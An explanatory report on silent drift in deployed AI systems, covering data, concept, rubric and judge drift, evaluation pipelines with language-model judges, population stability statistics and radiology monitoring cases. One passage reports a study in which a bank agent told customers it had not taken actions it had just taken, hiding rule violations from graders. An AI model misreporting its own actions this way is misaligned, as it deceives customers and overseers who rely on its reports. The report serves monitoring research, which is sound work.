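# Silent drift in deployed AI systems: data drift, concept drift and rubric drift in regulated use

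## The deployed system, its evaluation pipeline and the standard behind them

Silent drift is a change that affects whether an AI system meets its standard but does not show up in the metrics its operators monitor. It can arise wherever an organisation tests a system, deploys it and then relies on a dashboard to detect problems, as with fraud models, programs that read medical scans and assistants that answer customers' letters. In regulated work, the standard comes from outside the organisation, as a statute, a supervisor's rule or a clinical guideline. Operators cannot measure compliance with such a text directly, so they have to build an evaluation pipeline to estimate it. The pipeline, like the system, can change after approval.

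Most organisations now test AI systems before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and that the same system may respond differently to the same input. So measurement has to continue after release.

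### From a customer's message to a reported score

A hypothetical bank uses a language model, a program that generates text, to sort customer messages into complaints and other mail and to draft replies. When a customer writes that the bank charged her the same overdraft fee twice, the system files the message as a complaint and drafts a reply that apologises and offers a refund.

The system that produced this draft consists of the model and the software around it, often called a harness, which supplies the bank's policy and the customer's records, controls which tools the model may use, and may check its actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases at a simulated bank, under conduct rules paraphrased from European Union law. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed each action, and 82.1% when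 it could reach the policy manual only by searching. Another model's accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across harnesses. The test for whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), but the difference between harnesses was clear for the first model.

Suppose the bank sends 20,000 replies a week and draws 400 at random for scoring. It needs to store the log of the system's actions with the text of each sampled reply. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of rule violations, the system told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken. Anyone scoring the conversation alone would have recorded these violations as correct refusals.

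The next component is the judge, which at this bank is a second language model. It receives the customer's message, the relevant account facts, the draft reply and a rubric, meaning the written checks that the reply should pass. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the judge answered each check yes or no, and an output passed only if every answer was yes. Other designs are common. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes rubrics with ordered scales, unordered categories, weights, penalties and an option for the judge to abstain when the output contains too little information.

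How a pipeline combines the answers can matter more than the wording of any one check. If an output must pass all ten checks, and each check independently and wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs will pass (0.95^10). When Asgari and colleagues allowed one "no" per report under one rubric, keeping the judge's individual answers fixed, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

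Software then averages the verdicts. If 384 of the bank's 400 replies pass, the reported score is 96%, with a sampling error of about two points either way. A committee compares the score with its threshold, say 95%, and leaves the system running. This chain from sampled outputs to a reported score is the evaluation pipeline. In symbols, with f for the system, J for the judge and r for the rubric:

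S = (1/n) × Σ J(xᵢ, f(xᵢ); r)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sampled input, f(xᵢ) is the system's output for it, and n is the sample size. J returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The standard enters the formula only through r, which a person wrote or approved.

### The rubric as a translation

The invented bank works under a rule much like a real British one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers, and the FCA's *DISP 1.4 Complaints resolution rules* require a firm to explain its assessment, its decision and any offer of redress "in a way that is fair, clear and not misleading". A language model cannot apply those words consistently until someone decides what they mean in a letter about overdraft fees. The bank's staff might write four checks:

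- The reply states whether the bank upholds the complaint.
- It gives the reasons for that decision.
- It sets out any offer, including the amount.
- It contains nothing that the account records contradict.

Each check is defensible, but together they don't cover everything the rule requires. The rule also requires a prompt explanation, and nobody can verify promptness without dates. It also requires a competent, diligent and impartial investigation, but the reply may contain almost no evidence of one.

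Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of gap, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies their account of measurement to generative AI. A broad idea (here, fair treatment of complainants) first becomes an explicit definition. The definition then becomes an instrument (here, the rubric and its judge), which produces measurements. Keeping these steps separate distinguishes a lawyer's objection that the definition leaves out part of the rule, which is not a technical matter, from an engineer's objection that a check fails to capture the definition, which is.

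*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, shows how regulations are translated into tests. Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merged them into 53 "rule cards", each linking a legal provision to the behaviour it requires and the evidence that would show it. One card covers Regulation E, the US rule on errors in electronic payments. If a bank wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone, it must say so and give the address when the customer reports the error. The benchmark tests whether the agent gives this notice before asking the customer to confirm a draft dispute. People chose this sensible checkpoint; it is not in the regulation. Three software-engineering experts reviewed each mapping, and Yu and colleagues state that a pass does not establish legal compliance.

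An evaluation score depends on what the rubric checks. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right business result, such as a correctly filed dispute, but only 13.8% also passed the process checks. An operator whose rubric checked only results would have reported 69.3% for the same behaviour.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework led by Google, describes a similar process in medicine. Developers consolidate clinical guidelines into rubrics for language-model judges, which they then validate against experts' ratings. Those ratings are an imperfect reference, because two physicians rating the same material commonly diverge by 30 to 40% or more.

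An evaluation score depends on the rubric as well as the judge. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge with two rubrics as two different evaluators. In its example, a judge told only to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30. Asgari and colleagues measured the effect using reports on computer security that contained planted errors. Handwritten checks passed 96 to 100% of the correct reports under three judge models. Checks generated by a language model passed 0 to 4%, mostly because they required content that the task did not call for.

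Those three judges were all Anthropic Claude models, so the experiment probably understates the judge's share. Rao and Callison-Burch had models from two companies apply the same yes/no criteria to the same research reports. One system's reports scored 0.62 under Anthropic's judge and 0.77 under Google's. The judge's prompt also affects its decisions. In a test on graded chemistry answers, adding five worked examples corrected 54 of 819 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. A change of judge can therefore mean a new model or just a new prompt, so *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats the judge as one component of a controlled scoring protocol.

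### Six things that can change

X is an input and Y is the right answer to it. For the bank's sorting task, Y is "complaint" or "other mail"; for a drafted reply, Y is whatever the standard requires the reply to contain. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of message arrives. P(Y|X) is the probability that each possible answer is the right one, given the input. It is a probability because the message alone may not determine the right answer. For example, whether a customer is owed a refund can depend on facts she never mentions.

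Six things can change after approval.

| What changes | Name and definition | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Data drift: the distribution of inputs changes, while the relation between input and right answer stays the same | A new app brings in short, misspelt messages from customers who used to write letters |
| The right answer | Concept drift: a change in the world alters the right answer for the same input | A billing fault starts charging fees twice, so "Why is there a second fee?" now calls for a refund instead of an explanation |
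| The standard | Change of standard: the rule that defines a right answer changes, whether or not the world has | The regulator widens "complaint" to include messages about minor inconvenience |
| The rubric | Rubric drift: the gap grows between what the rubric rewards and what the standard requires | Staff delete the check on reasons because too many replies fail it |
| The judge | Judge drift: the judge scores the same output differently under the same rubric | A vendor updates the judge's model, which begins to accept a vague apology as an explanation |
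| The system itself | System change: a new model, prompt, document or tool alters the output for the same input | An engineer shortens the prompt, and drafts stop stating the amount of the refund |

Data drift is a change in P(X). Concept drift and a change of standard both alter P(Y|X), and some writers group them together. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists new medical guidelines among the causes of concept drift. Separate names are useful because a new rule usually has a text and a date that a compliance officer can look up, while concept drift caused by something like a billing fault begins without a published notice.

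The overall frequency of each right answer, P(Y), can also change. For example, complaints might rise from a tenth of the mail to a fifth. This doesn't need a seventh row, because P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|X) over all inputs, weighted by P(X), so it can change only if P(Y|X) or P(X) does.

The six are not independent either. The real definition of the bank's Y is the FCA's glossary entry for *complaint*, which covers "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not", but generally only where the customer alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. If the regulator struck out the second "material", the bank's unedited rubric would immediately be out of date, so a single change to the standard would have caused rubric drift. The standard can also shift while the rule keeps its wording. The FCA lists the decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service,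 which settles disputes between customers and firms, among the factors that may bear on a complaint, so new decisions can change what counts as a proper assessment.

### What makes a change silent

A change is silent relative to a set of monitored numbers if it affects whether the system meets its standard while those numbers stay within their usual range. Suppose the bank monitors its weekly pass rate, mail volume and reply time. A change that is silent relative to these three might show up at once in a count of customers who write back to complain. A claim that a drift is silent is therefore incomplete unless it names the numbers.

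This happens easily because the formula for S includes neither Y nor the standard. If the right answer changes and the judge receives no new facts through the account records, only sampling noise will move the score. Changes in the system or the judge can also move it, but they can cancel out. For example, worse replies and a more lenient judge may again produce a score of 96%.

Late or missing labels are the most common reason that drift goes unseen. A label is the correct answer for an item, taken from a real outcome or a qualified person. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, where customers must first notice the charge, and can last months or years in medicine. During this period an operator can see a change in P(X), because the inputs are available,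 but cannot see a change in P(Y|X) that leaves the inputs looking the same, so every check on the input distribution may pass while the decisions get worse. The FCA expects firms to address almost all complaints within eight weeks, which gives a sense of the delay at the bank. Disputes that go on to the ombudsman take longer.

An average can also hide poor performance in a small group. If customers in arrears receive 4% of replies, and the pass rate for that group falls from 95% to 70%, the bank's overall score drops by one point, well within its sampling error. Dolin and colleagues warn of the same effect among subgroups of patients. The simulated bank provides a measured example, though across types of rule rather than groups of people. In a plain harness, where the model called one tool at a time with the full manual in view, the four models together handled 88.8% of cases correctly. They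 handled only 67% correctly on withdrawals from credit agreements, where the rule depends on counting days.

Finally, the judge may change along with the system it evaluates. If a bank builds both on one vendor's model, a single update can change both, so that the new judge scores the new system's habits favourably. Even without an update, weaknesses that the judge and the system share go unmeasured. When Huyut had a copy of the same model review each action, violations across all the rules fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, but the result on credit withdrawals did not improve, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days just as the agent had. That reviewer blocked actions rather than scoring them, but a judge built on the same model would presumably make the same mistake.

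### What regulated use adds

Unlike a shop that deploys a chatbot, a bank or hospital usually cannot decide for itself what counts as good enough. Approval of its system also rests on evidence gathered at one date, and someone must be able to show later that the conclusion drawn from that evidence still holds, whatever form the monitoring duty takes in its sector.

The evidence covers only what the organisation tested. Huyut argues that validation should apply to the model and harness together, and the figures support this. The same model's result was 93.6% with a reviewer but 82.1% with a search tool, so a file recording only the first result is little evidence of how the second setup performs. An engineer could switch between them in an afternoon, and the model's name in the bank's inventory would stay the same.

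Showing that the conclusion still holds is harder than showing that the system still works. Rao and colleagues distinguish functionality monitoring, which tests whether a system continues to work as intended, from compliance monitoring, which tests whether it adheres to the relevant rules. After a change of standard, a system can keep working as intended but no longer comply. Compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of the workshop remarks and literature they collected, and the difficulties people raised about it mostly concerned what to monitor. Monitoring is limited in medicine as well. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

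In the case of the invented bank, a supervisor might ask in November about replies sent in March. To answer, the bank needs information that a series of weekly pass rates doesn't contain: the messages, the drafts, the log of actions and the account facts as they stood in March; which versions of the system, the rubric and the judge were in use; and what the rule required at the time.

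## Data drift: when the inputs change

Suppose that between March and November the invented bank's customers change how they write to it. In March, 60% of messages come by letter, 30% by email and 10% through the bank's new app. By November, 40% come by letter, 35% by email and 25% through the app. Any given message still calls for the same answer, so only P(X) has changed. This is data drift, which statisticians usually call covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable).

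Data drift can make a system's results worse even when the right answers stay the same, because few systems handle all inputs equally well. Suppose the bank's standard is met by 98% of replies to letters, 96% of replies to emails and 84% of replies to the short, misspelt app messages. In March the overall rate is 0.60 × 98 + 0.30 × 96 + 0.10 × 84 = 96%. In November it is 0.40 × 98 + 0.35 × 96 + 0.25 × 84 = 93.8%, which is below the bank's threshold of 95%. If the system had handled all three channels equally well, the same change in the mix would not have affected the overall rate. The size of a shift therefore doesn't determine how much harm it does, and measuring the harm requires labels, although measuring the size does not.

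### Label shift and broken feeds

In label shift, how common each correct answer is changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write the new joint distribution of inputs x and answers y as q(y)p(x|y) under label shift and as q(x)p(y|x) under covariate shift, where p is the old distribution and q is the new one.

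The difference matters for ambiguous messages. Suppose complaints rise from 10% to 20% of the mail, and complainants write just as they always did. The sentence "Please look at my fees" appears in 6% of complaints and 2% of other mail. The share of messages with that sentence that are complaints then rises from 25% (0.006 out of 0.024) to 43% (0.012 out of 0.028). P(Y|X) has changed, and a model tuned to the old mix will file too many of these messages as other mail. Complaints can also become more common under data drift, for instance if app users complain more and send a larger share of the mail, but then the probability that any particular message is a complaint stays the same. Telling the two cases apart requires labels or a well-founded assumption about the cause, in addition to the inputs.

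A broken data feed can also look like drift. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs of one algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, fell to zero because the description attached to the scans had changed and the routing software no longer recognised them. A count of runs exposed the fault, whereas a test comparing new images with old ones would have had no new images to compare.

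Some measurement problems are harder to spot. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a credit score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender then checks every potential customer's file for marketing purposes, each customer gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. Three enquiries now indicate the risk that two used to, so strictly speaking this isn't data drift. Stability metrics cannot distinguish such a case from a real change in the population, so someone has to find the cause. If a software fault cut the bank's messages off at 200 characters, the length statistics would suggest that customers had started writing less. The right response would be to fix the software, not to retrain the model on truncated text.

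### The population stability index

Banks most often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's current share, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

For the bank's three channels, the calculation is as follows.

| Channel | March (q) | November (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Contribution |
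|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.405 | 0.081 |
| Email | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.008 |
| App | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.226 |

The index is about 0.23. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative, and growth in one channel cannot cancel decline in another. The share of letters changed by more percentage points, but the app contributes most because the logarithm depends on proportional change and the app's share grew two and a half times.

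A quantity such as message length must be divided into bands before the formula can be applied. The formula also fails when a category is new. If the bank began to accept voice notes, q for that channel would be zero and the index would be infinite.

du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to explain to a committee. Take the smaller of the two shares in each category and add them up. Here that gives 40 + 30 + 10 = 80%, so four fifths of the distribution overlaps and one fifth has moved.

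### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds come from

By custom, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. With an index of 0.23, the bank would investigate. But Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, sets the threshold for a severe difference at 0.2, which would place the same mail in the worst category.

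Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, call the customary benchmarks arbitrary and trace them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who used them in an example without stating a statistical hypothesis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, had already objected that people use the benchmarks without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

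Those rates depend heavily on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios with ten equally likely risk categories. With 50 borrowers and no change in the population, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples. They then simulated a moderate shift in the population, with a true divergence of 0.1. For the same shift, the index was high enough to prompt a rebuild of the model in 54.6% of samples of 50 borrowers and in 0.03% of samples of 500.

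When nothing has changed and the reference shares are known, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories. For the bank's three channels, chance alone would push the index above 0.015 about one week in twenty with a weekly sample of 400 messages, and above 0.0003 equally often with all 20,000. An index of 0.23 is therefore too large to be noise, and so is 0.05, even though it is conventionally considered stable.

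Fixed thresholds can also miss changes in real portfolios. In one group of 2,000 borrowers at a large South African lender, a risk category with an expected 200 members had 260, and another had 160. The index was 0.025, well within the range usually considered safe.

Strict significance tests have the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine 100,000 customers at each of two dates, with the share of men moving from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would care about the change.

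Potgieter and colleagues propose testing instead whether any category has moved by more than a tolerance set in advance. This is a better test, but the tolerance they recommend depends on sample size and the number of categories. It is about four percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20. A bank that wants the tolerance to reflect harm still has to work out how much harm a given shift would do. The customary thresholds are good enough for deciding which inputs to look at first, but a value below 0.1 is weak evidence that a system still meets its standard.

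### Tests for text and images

The mix of channels can stay the same even when customers start writing about a new product or in another language. To compare the messages themselves, an operator can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts or images get similar lists. The operator can then group the embeddings into clusters and use the stability index to measure how much the clusters' shares have changed. Three other methods need no categories.

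The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one ordered quantity at a time, such as message length. For every possible length, it computes the share of old messages and the share of new messages at or below that length. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of March messages and 55% of November messages have at most 20 words, the gap at that length is 0.25. The test does not suit channels, which have no natural order. For an embedding of 32 numbers, the operator runs 32 tests and adjusts for the higher chance of a false alarm, typically with the Bonferroni correction. At a significance level of 5%, the operator then flags drift only if at least one test has a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

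Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It needs a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items and falls towards zero as they grow further apart. In words:

MMD² = average similarity among old items + average similarity among new items − 2 × average similarity between old and new items

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To test whether an observed value is too large to be chance, the operator pools the items, randomly splits them into two groups, recalculates the value, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the observed one.

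The last method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The operator trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 held-out messages, an accuracy of 54% or more, or 46% or less, would happen by chance only about once in a hundred trials. The messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new also show a person what has changed.

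Information stored with a medical image can also help detect drift. CheXstray, a monitoring design described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), combines scanner metadata, the model's predicted probabilities and compressed image features into a single drift score.

### How well the tests detect shifts

*Failing Loudly* was an influential early comparison of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues used two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They altered the test data, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, and measured how often each method detected the change.

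The best approach overall also needed little extra computation. It applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with the Bonferroni correction, to each of the probabilities that the deployed classifier already produced. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The classifier trained to separate old from new images detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. The best version of MMD, which the team ran only up to 1,000 images, detected 43% with 100 images and 61% with 1,000.

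Label shift was hard to detect. When the team removed examples of one digit or object, the best method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. The images were simple and the changes artificial, so these percentages don't transfer to a bank or a hospital. But they show that a week without alerts on a small sample is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Evidence from live systems is still scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and just nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Many of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of companies that sell the tools.

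### Alarms without harm

Inputs can shift a great deal without any loss of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects on a turntable, treating one half of the rotation as old data and the other half as new. Their tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned slightly differently.

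In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) directly tested the difference between detection and harm. They used two published chest X-ray classifiers and altered images in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring the image or covering its centre. For each condition, they compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. One monitor applied MMD to a compressed version of the network's internal representation of the images, and a second applied it to the network's output scores for five diseases. The first raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates of 3 to 7%.

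The team then changed the internal representation only in directions that do not affect the output of the network's final layer. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so no diagnosis could have changed. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six trials and the output monitor in none. The alarms correctly detected a change in the distribution, but that change did not affect the classifier's accuracy.

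Monitoring outputs alone is not enough. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome). But it predicted loss of AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, less accurately than guessing the average loss. The representation monitor predicted AUC loss better.

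Both original classifiers fell short of a quality bar the team had set in advance, so the exact rates should be treated with caution, but two further models that exceeded it reproduced the main result. The team also deliberately shifted those two models' output scores, and the representation monitor missed all six shifts, including some that worsened the Brier score. The altered images were laboratory tests, but Badea and colleagues also cite a study by Kore and colleagues of a large real-world series of chest X-rays, in which input monitors detected changes while aggregate performance held steady.

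These results support the main objection to monitoring inputs, that staff will spend their time on alarms unrelated to harm and eventually stop responding. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that described problems with alert quality or thresholds, including alarm fatigue, where badly set thresholds desensitise engineers to warnings. Nine reported difficulty in separating real drift from seasonal variation, batch effects and noise. A bank that gets a wave of overdraft queries every January will detect apparent drift each time unless it compares the month with earlier Januaries. Repeated testing also adds false alarms.

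The case for monitoring inputs is that they arrive long before labels do, and that labels can be expensive. In medicine, as *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (2025) points out, labels may require tests that patients would not otherwise need. The Mayo team's experience suggests that early warning is useful. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists were often the ones who reported that an algorithm's results were missing, and their reports were late as a consequence. The team now finds many such faults first.

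The best reply to the objection is to treat an alarm as a reason to collect labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the deployed model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample, which would mean between 20 and 200 of the bank's 20,000 weekly messages. Because these are the most unusual messages, the result may overstate the problem in the mail as a whole. The method also requires someone who can label the items right away. A trained employee can decide in minutes whether a message is a complaint, but nobody can say today whether a new borrower will repay. The reply therefore largely succeeds in cases like the bank's. Where labels take years, an input alarm can still prompt a search for the cause, but it cannot show whether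 the system has become less accurate.

### Harm without alarms

Collecting labels only after an alarm misses any shift that doesn't trigger one. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 messages a week, and the share from customers with a particular type of loan rises from 1% to 2%. If the system handles only 40% of these messages properly, failures in this group double from 120 to 240 a week, but the overall pass rate falls by only about half a percentage point. With two categories, this loan and everything else, the stability index is only 0.007. A significance test on all 20,000 messages would easily detect the change, but a test on the weekly sample of 400 usually wouldn't.

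Embedding tests have the same weakness. With 100 images, the best approach in *Failing Loudly* detected 64% of shifts when all the images were affected, but 25% when only 10% were. With 1,000 images, the detection rates were 84% and 54%. A monitor can also miss changes in whatever its compression step discards. When Badea and colleagues altered the internal representation only in directions outside the 64 components that their monitor kept, the monitor raised no alarms in six trials.

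This happened at the Mayo Clinic, where an algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build three-dimensional images. During much of 2024, the monthly share of runs that crashed kept rising, while the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists reported individual failures, but each one looked different. The team didn't see until the annual review that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce larger images and thinner slices than the scanners used to develop the algorithm. After each crash, a specialist had to draw the outline from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Because the crashes left errors in the log, they were much easier to catch than plausible but wrong outlines would have been.

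### Responding to data drift

The Mayo case shows the value of slicing, or measuring performance separately for each group of inputs. The bank could report a pass rate for each channel. If it kept drawing its 400 replies at random, about 100 would come from the app in November, and a pass rate of 84% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Drawing similar numbers from each channel would narrow the app's margin, and the bank could still calculate an overall score by weighting each channel by its share of the mail.

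Slicing works only for groups somebody has thought of, and at first nobody at Mayo thought to slice by image size. Random audits help cover the groups nobody thought of. For AI systems that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends monitoring patient subgroups and suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the system called normal.

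Reweighting uses old labelled data to estimate performance on the new mix. Each old item receives the weight p/q, its category's new share divided by its old one. For the bank, that is 0.67 for letters, 1.17 for emails and 2.5 for app messages. Applied to the March results, these weights give the 93.8% calculated earlier and require no new labels. The estimate is less precise, because 400 reweighted items give about as much information as 308 ordinary ones. Engineers can use the same weights in training, so that inputs that have become more common count for more. For label shift, each weight is the new frequency of a right answer divided by its old frequency.

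The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed within each category, which new inputs alone cannot confirm. It also requires old examples of every kind of new input. The bank could not get an estimate for voice notes by reweighting, because its March data would contain none. The Mayo team was in a similar position, since the development data for its artery algorithm came only from the older type of scanner.

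In that situation, an organisation can retrain the system on labelled examples of the new inputs. If the bank rents a language model and cannot retrain it, the nearest equivalent may be to add examples of app messages to the prompt. Either way, the bank would need time to collect the new examples and would have to test the changed system before release.

Restricting use is faster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability holds only within a stated operating envelope, which includes the distribution of inputs. When inputs move outside it, the organisation can stop using the system for those inputs until it has evidence that the system handles them reliably. The bank might send all app messages to staff while letters and emails continue as before. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*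 (2026) recommends that monitoring plans have clear ownership and "stop rules", so that staff don't have to improvise this decision.

The Mayo team changed its routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model for the new scanners. The new rules saved time even before that model was ready, because the algorithm had often run for more than an hour on oversized images before crashing, longer than a specialist needed to do the work by hand. A few scans that broke the rules still reached the algorithm because someone forced them through.

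## Concept drift: when the right answer changes

Excluding unfamiliar inputs, as the Mayo team did, doesn't help when the right answer changes but the inputs look the same. Suppose a bank's customers write, "There are two fees on my account." In March, most of them have been charged twice because of a billing fault and want their money back, so the system is usually right to file the message as a complaint. By November the bank has repaired the fault, but a new statement layout splits each fee into two lines, and most people who send the same message only want to know what the lines mean. The message arrives about as often as before, and the system still files it as a complaint, which is now usually wrong.

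Concept drift is a change in the world that alters P(Y|X). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls it "real" concept drift and notes that it can happen with or without a change in the inputs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of statins, which made older models of heart risk inaccurate because patients with the same readings became less likely to have a heart attack.

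Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. Like Dolin and colleagues, they classify revised diagnostic criteria, which this report calls a change of standard, as concept drift. They also classify a manufacturer's decision to move its device's alert threshold, which this report calls a system change, as concept drift.

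### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Gama and colleagues describe several patterns that concept drift can follow over time. In sudden drift, a new relation replaces the old one at once, as when a billing fault begins overnight. In incremental drift, the relation changes in many small steps. If interest rates rise month after month, the share of borrowers on a given income who fall behind gradually rises too. In gradual drift, the old and new relations alternate until the new one takes over. If the bank introduced its new statements branch by branch, the sentence about two fees would mean one thing from some customers and another from the rest. In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns, perhaps every January. A brief burst of odd cases is an outlier and requires no change to the system.

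These patterns affect what a monitor should compare. Under incremental drift, each week looks much like the last, so the bank should compare new results with those from the time of approval. When a relation recurs, an old version of the model may work better than a retrained one. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that, in medicine, gradual drift occurs over five to ten years and abrupt drift over days or weeks.

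### Why inputs and outputs cannot reveal it

Suppose the bank's system flags 2,000 of the week's 20,000 messages as complaints. Of those, 1,800 (90%) might really be complaints, or only 1,200 (60%), and staff can't tell which without phoning the customers.

1. The messages are the same in both worlds.
2. The system is the same, so its outputs are the same too, including its confidence in each one.
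3. A monitor without labels calculates its numbers from the messages, the outputs and things derived from them, such as embeddings or a judge's verdicts.
4. Every such number is therefore the same in both worlds, and any alarm goes off in both or in neither.

With random samples of messages, the numbers would vary from week to week, but their distribution would be the same in both worlds. An alarm that goes off by chance in 5% of weeks in the good world would also go off in 5% of weeks in the bad one. More data or a better statistic wouldn't help. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as a mathematical boundary rather than an engineering shortcoming.

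Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an analyst who knows the exact old joint distribution of inputs and answers, and the exact new distribution of inputs, can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if a further assumption determines the new P(Y|X).

In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) pooled estimates of how likely a classifier was to be wrong about each of 10,000 small images, and used the result to detect failure. Detection was measured by AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The detector scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted by noise and similar damage, but exactly 0.500 under concept drift, when the images stayed the same and only the labels changed.

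Whether a change counts as concept drift or data drift depends on what counts as an input. If the bank had given its system the statement layout along with each message, the right answer for a given message and layout might never have changed, and the switch of layout would have shown up as data drift. This is a reason to record facts like software versions, price changes and new treatments, though someone has to suspect that a fact matters before recording it.

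### Assumptions that would get around the argument

Some researchers claim to detect concept drift without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) calls labels superfluous for detection and proposes to track P(Y|X) "vicariously". In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) apply statistical process control to the same problem. Such methods can succeed when the inputs change along with the right answers, which *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies as the usual assumption behind label-free detectors.

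It's often reasonable to assume that concept drift comes with a change in the inputs, since an event as large as a pandemic changes both. The assumption is weaker in fraud detection, because criminals have a reason to make their payments look ordinary. Solozobov describes evasion attacks, in which the fraud pattern changes but the input distribution, P(X), doesn't.

The bank can also assume label shift, in which case the change in inputs determines the new P(Y|X). If it assumes data drift instead, it can estimate accuracy by reweighting its old labels. But the two assumptions can lead to different results from the same data.

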